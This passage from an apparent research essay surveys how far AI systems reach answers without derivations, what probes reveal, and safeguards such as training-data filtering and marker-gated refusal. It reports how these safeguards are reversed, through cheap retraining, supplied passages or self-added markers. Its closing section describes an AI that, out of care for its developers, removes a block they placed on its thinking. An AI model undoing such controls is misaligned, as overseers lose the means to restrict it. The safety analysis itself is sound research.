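He and colleagues tested this with a task that amounts to following five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them. Each move is one of 60 permitted rearrangements, and the model has to name the single rearrangement that all the moves add up to. A blind guess is right 1.7% of the time. Small models trained to write down the running result after every move were right every time, on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models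 that wrote down only some of the running results also did no better than guessing.

A long list of steps isn't enough to cause this. He and colleagues used another task with 60 possible answers, which is like turning a dial with 60 positions. The order of the turns makes no difference, so a model can add them up in parallel, and small models solved lists of 128 turns without writing anything. With the cups, the order matters, so a model can only combine moves that are next to each other. It can combine many neighbouring pairs at once and then pair up the results, which reduces 128 moves to one in seven rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, and nobody knows a method that handles every length in a fixed number of rounds. A model that writes nothing has a fixed number of layers, so it eventually runs out of them as the lists get longer.

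Larger models showed the same collapse. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, solved 62% of cup-like problems with four moves when it could write out its reasoning, but at most 3% at any length without the reasoning. On ordinary mathematics, replacing the finished chain of reasoning with filler lowered four models' scores by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 points on the 2024 AIME.

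He and colleagues also cut the chains short to see when the model reached the answer. On the AIME problems, Qwen3-32B was right 13% of the time with the first quarter of its chain, 33% with half and 60% with three quarters. The answer already appeared in 16%, 38% and 68% of those shortened chains. This model therefore mostly reached its answers while writing the reasoning, not before.

Even Astra has limits. It solved 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are similar but add arithmetic, when answering at once. Subramani also gave it a coded message with one worked example, and it failed to decode it in all 20 attempts.

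Relying on these limits for a particular question is risky. The theorem applies once a problem is long enough for a given model, and the necessary length grows with the model's size. Without writing out steps, He and colleagues' two-layer models could follow about 8 moves of the cups, the four-layer models about 30, and the eight-layer models about 110. A problem that one model cannot solve without written steps may therefore be easy for its successor.

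### Right answers with faulty proofs

A model can write out its reasoning and still give an answer that doesn't come from a valid derivation. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced IneqMath, a set of olympiad-level problems in which models either find the best possible bound on an expression or decide which of two expressions is larger. One automated judge checked the final answer, and four others checked the steps for different kinds of mistakes. Models often had the right answer, but accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points when the steps had to be right too. OpenAI's o1 got less than 10% of the problems fully right.

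A solver can reach an answer before working it out by guessing that the variables are equal. For positive a and b, setting a = b in a/b + b/a gives 2, which is the smallest possible value, but a proof also has to show that no other choice gives less. The same guess fails on other problems. If a, b and c are at least 0 and add up to 3, setting them equal gives a²b + b²c + c²a = 3, but the largest value is 4, reached at a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0. A solver who always tries equal values will be right often enough to become confident and will sometimes be wrong.

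Newer models are much better at proofs. According to figures that be7a (2026) posted from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 97.6% on the USAMO, the United States mathematical olympiad, which asks for full proofs. Claude Opus 4.6, released only a few months earlier, scored 42.3%. The computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures in the autumn of 2026 went far beyond both results. IneqMath is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can prove, but it still shows that a system can often find a correct conclusion when it can't produce a valid proof. A model that could write a proof but declined to could use the same shortcuts.

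### Internal signs that an answer will be right

If models have something like a feeling of knowing, it may be detectable before they answer. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal numbers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to the numbers recorded after a model had read a trivia question but before it had written anything. They used models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether the coming answer would be right better than the models' stated confidence did. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, but much less well on questions that needed mathematical reasoning.

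A probe can also work for programming. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe fitted to predict whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Given one task the model later passed and one it later failed, the probe ranked them correctly 88% of the time, compared with 66% for a prediction based only on the length of the question.

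A probe can rank tasks well without giving good credences. If it gave 0.51 to every task the model would pass and 0.50 to every task it would fail, it would rank them perfectly, but nobody could use it to decide how much to bet. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a prediction and what happens, is a better measure here. A perfect score is 0, and always giving 0.5 for yes-or-no outcomes scores 0.25. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), probes on models that could ask a teacher for help scored from 0.157 for a small Qwen3 model to 0.121 for a larger one. These scores are clearly better than 0.25, but a calibrated predictor that always gave 0.99 would score about 0.01.

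The problem that Reder and Ritter found in people also applies to probes. A probe may be detecting that a question looks easy or familiar, rather than that the model has begun to find the answer. A teacher who has never met a student can predict fairly well which exam questions the student will get right, just by reading the questions.

Comparing different answers to the same question can separate the two, because the difficulty is the same. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison in a model that runs its layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, simple features of the text ranked right answers above wrong ones hardly better than chance, at 0.515. Adding the model's internal numbers raised this to 0.758. Across different questions, however, another method that used only the visible text did about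 as well as the internal numbers. Difficulty can't explain the improvement between answers to the same question, so it is evidence that the model's internal state reflects how a particular attempt is going, although the model had already begun to reason by then.

Probes can also find right answers that a model doesn't give. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares a probe fitted to the correct option with one fitted to the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model. This doesn't quite mean that the model knew the answer, because fitting the probe required correct answers, and the probe may have learned something from them that the model never used. Still, a model's failure to answer, or even its wrong answer, isn't good evidence that it lacks the information.

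### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

Whether an untried engine would run depends partly on facts that someone has to measure, so hunches about experiments matter as well as those about mathematics. In 2025, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave models and neuroscientists two versions of a published study's summary, one with altered results. The models picked the real version 81% of the time on average, and the neuroscientists 63%. The models were right more often when they were more confident.

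*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task, which was to read descriptions of two ideas for improving AI systems and pick the one that had done better on a given set of tests. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even when they could search for related papers. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas was right 77% of the time. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts.

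The trained model hadn't run any of the experiments, and internal calculation could not have replaced them. It presumably learned which kinds of ideas tend to work, much as a logical inductor learns from a long series of settled statements. Without that training, the other models' general knowledge didn't help with this task. A developer who wanted an AI to have no opinion about some kind of experiment would therefore have to consider which past results it learns from.

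Published papers may make the task look easier than it is, because researchers rarely publish a new idea that did worse than the old one. The trained model's accuracy on unpublished projects was 64%. If the claim in the title of *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) is correct, newer general models may not do much better without similar training.

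An accuracy of 64% or even 77% is useful for deciding which experiment to run first, but it is far too low for getting a design by asking about one detail after another. If 100 independent answers each have a 77% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is about 4 in a trillion.

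## What does restraint on inference still protect?

A prediction that is right 64% of the time is worse than a proof. One that is right 99% of the time can be nearly as useful as a proof, but a reasoner that has declined the derivation still lacks several things.

### What the derivation would have added

A reasoner that is confident without a derivation has nothing to show anyone who doubts it. If an AI gives a credence of 0.99 that an engine would run, other people can judge that number only by how often the AI has been right before. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians value proofs because proofs give reasons that don't rest on testimony. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, says that the correctness of a formal proof no longer depends on the author's reputation or diligence. By the day after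 Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and checkers in several programming languages accepted it, all without anyone needing to know how confident Claude was.

The reasoner also can't find its own mistakes. If it is calibrated and gives 0.99 to each of 500 statements, about five of them are false, but it doesn't know which five. If the errors were independent, a plan that needed all 500 to be true would have less than a 1% chance of working. Deriving the statements one by one would expose the false ones. A formal proof is the most thorough check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that it involves checking every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

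Understanding is harder to define. The philosopher Yehuda Rav argues in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* that mathematical knowledge lies in ordinary proofs, which contain far more than the theorems that summarise them. Tao adds that many applications become feasible only after mathematicians have thoroughly understood a theory. An AI might be sure an engine would run because a hundred similar engines have run, yet not know which feature makes them work. It might then be unable to adapt the engine to a different fuel.

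But having a derivation doesn't guarantee understanding. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no readable paper with the proof. Alpöge first said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, then called the figure a joke and put it at about 60,000. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes an AI proof of a weaker statement, with implications one mathematician called "staggering", that human experts did manage to unpack.

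Finally, the reasoner often lacks the witness. People whom Google's zero-knowledge proof convinced still had no circuit for breaking Bitcoin's cryptography.

### When a high credence is enough

None of this matters to someone who only has to decide whether to act. Suppose acting on a statement gains b if the statement is true and loses c if it is false, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. With a credence of p, the expected gain from acting is

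p × b − (1 − p) × c.

This is positive when p is greater than c/(b + c). If b is 1 and c is 99, the threshold is 0.99. A reasoner with a credence of 0.995 should act, and so should one with a proof.

The derivation may still be worth having. At a credence of 0.995, the expected gain from acting is 0.995 − 0.495 = 0.5. A reasoner that could settle the question first would act only if the statement was true, for an expected gain of 0.995. The derivation is therefore worth up to 0.495, almost as much as the expected gain from acting without it. At a credence of 0.9999, it is worth only about 0.01. Near-certainty therefore fully replaces a derivation only when the credence is well above the threshold.

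The credence also has to be accurate. If a reasoner reports a credence of 0.995 but is right only 97% of the time, the expected value of acting is 0.97 − 2.97 = −2. Small calibration errors matter most when a mistake would be very harmful, which is also when people would most like a proof.

The threshold can be very low for an attacker. A thief who would gain 99 from a successful attempt and lose 1 from a failed one should try whenever the chance of success is above 0.01. A restraint that held an AI's credence at 0.5 would stop the cautious reasoner in the first example, but the thief could still act on the AI's guess. Keeping credences low therefore protects mainly against acts by people who would lose a lot if they failed.

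### Stronger restraints

Developers who want more protection than a declined derivation gives have several options.

| Restraint | What it blocks | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting which questions the AI works on | Deliberate work on the subject | Opinions that come from related work | Harmless questions go unanswered |
| Allowing only crude models of the subject | Detailed answers, including most designs | Confident answers based on averages | Worse predictions wherever detail matters |
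| Withholding premises or evidence | Proofs, and often confidence | Guesses from other facts, and anything the AI learns later | Ignorance of neighbouring subjects |
| Barring a belief from use in decisions | Acts that rely on the belief | The belief itself | Beneficial acts are lost too |

Limiting questions works well when finding the answer takes a lot of deliberate effort. For example, no AI would factor a number as large as RSA-896 by accident. This restraint works badly for a question like whether 333 is prime, which an AI can answer in passing while doing ordinary arithmetic. Refusing based on the question alone also turns away many harmless questions.

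Limiting how an AI models people restricts the detail of its models more than its confidence in its predictions. Suppose an AI may predict people only from averages, and 99% of customers accept a website's standard terms. The AI can be 99% sure that the next customer will accept them, even though it hasn't modelled that customer's mind. The limit would answer the worry that a detailed model of a person might itself suffer. It would protect less against manipulation, because the AI could still use averages to find the sales pitch that works on most people. The AI would also be worst at predicting unusual people, who might be the ones a doctor or teacher most needs its help with.

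### Withholding training data

Developers can withhold premises from a language model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could keep a model from learning facts that bear on biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering, and measured their knowledge with a public set of questions on subjects such as virology. Experts had written the questions to be related to the danger but harmless in themselves.

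The filter looked for terms on a blocklist that another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the risky subjects. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

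Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the original test, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and worse than the unfiltered model on the 868 questions. On subjects other than biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

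The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with further training. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after the main training could resist. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly weakened one of those later safeguards, but had no effect on the filtered models.

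However, the filtered models could use the missing facts once someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with Claude's help, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Filtering had removed premises but not the ability to reason from them, so a model with a search engine might find what its developers withheld. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the models from using the passages. But no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both further training and supplied passages.

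O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, but this didn't help and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subjects. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well. If so, withholding facts may not prevent good guesses by a model that has read enough about similar subjects.

#### Newer results

Filtering can be much more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, removing individual tokens about it and leaving the rest of each document in place. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. The model scored around chance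 on two sets of medical examination questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Heavier filtering still reduced performance in biology somewhat, but less than removing whole documents did.

Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

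The loss varied widely between viruses, which the average doesn't show. Most of it was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and almost none was in the family that includes influenza. A developer who filtered viral proteins for fear of new influenza strains would have gained very little on this test.

Reversing the filter was also cheap. Further training on the withheld proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, even with the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long training attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. The data may be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the public dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and really dangerous material would probably need scarcer expertise. The withheld protein sequences, though, came from a public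 database. A filter can keep a model from learning the withheld material, but it does little to stop someone who already has the data and a copy of the model from training it back in.

#### Traces that a filter misses

A model can sometimes work out a withheld fact from the information that remains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that a model trained on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities could then say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning. This was unreliable, especially for small models and complicated patterns. Still, someone who censors a logical inductor's proofs faces the same problem, because the inductor may work out a withheld conclusion from what remains.

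Filters also make mistakes, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a method meant to tolerate them. The researchers set aside some of the model's parameters to learn biology, then deleted those parameters, instead of removing biology text from the training data. Unlabeled biology text still mostly changed the same parameters, so the deletion removed much of what the model had learned from it. When some labels were wrong, this method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing knowledge of biology and keeping other knowledge.

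The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that withholding material by filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this may be because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model doesn't need any particular fact to be rude or to try to help with a harmful request.

The same tools also pose a political risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that they can remove historical events or unwelcome opinions. Someone who filters public data could also affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing what the filter removes, but for dangerous subjects the list would also show people where to look.

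### Believing something without acting on it

Suppose a juror hears a confession that the judge then tells the jury to ignore. She may be unable to stop believing the defendant is guilty, but she can refuse to use the confession in reaching her verdict.

L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief, which is involuntary and comes in degrees, from acceptance, which is a voluntary policy of using a statement as a premise when deciding what to do or think. Alston builds on this distinction in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. Michael Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that what a person reasonably accepts can change with the context. A woman deciding whether she can afford to build a house might assume that every bill will be as high as the builders say it could be. If someone offered her a bet on the total cost, she would use a lower figure.

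If developers can't keep an AI's credence in a claim low, they could still restrict how it uses the claim. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.995 that an engine would run. Developers might let it use this belief in safety warnings but not in plans for building anything. The AI would then plan as though the question were open, even if its credence was above the threshold for acting.

Barring the AI from using one premise isn't enough, though. On Cohen's account, anyone who accepts P and that P implies F is committed to F. An AI that may not use F must therefore also stop using P or the implication, much as a censor has to cut every proof. This loses less than censorship does, because the AI still believes both and can use them for other purposes. But a belief can influence a decision without appearing as a premise, for example by affecting which experiments the AI suggests first, and that influence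 would be hard to detect.

A stricter rule would let the AI use a mathematical statement in risky decisions only if it had proved the statement. Declining to prove it would then prevent the act, however sure the AI was. With the stakes from before and a credence of 0.9999, following this rule would give up an expected gain of 0.99. The rule also couldn't cover claims about engines, which depend partly on measurements.

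*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a restraint for language models that likewise leaves knowledge in place. The researchers train a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker and to refuse otherwise. The software that runs the model adds the marker where users can't write, and the model refuses users who paste it into their questions. Trusted people can still use the knowledge, but the researchers acknowledge the danger if someone gets around the marker. Anyone who downloaded the model and ran it with their own software could add the marker.

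### Would a capable AI keep the restraint?

Yudkowsky allowed that a practical level of ignorance may be enough. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a 2024 forum post, argues that a capable AI would find a reason to remove a block on its thinking. In its example, developers stop an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences, in case reasoning about what they would do lets them influence it. The AI reads a science fiction story about a mysterious bandit who may not be on Earth, begins to wonder whether its own developers are who they seem to be, and then notices the block. The developers probably meant well, but a distant superintelligence impersonating them would want the same block. Because the AI cares about the real developers, it removes the block to check. The post acknowledges that this is only one scenario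 and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it. Still, it shows that good values might not make an AI keep a block and could even give it a reason to remove one. But the scenario requires an AI that can find the block and rewrite itself. A model that lacks some facts because its training data was filtered has no block to remove, although it could still look for the facts if it had a search engine and some reason to want them. Yudkowsky's lower standard therefore seems reasonable for an AI that can't change itself or freely gather information, and much less safe for one that can do both.
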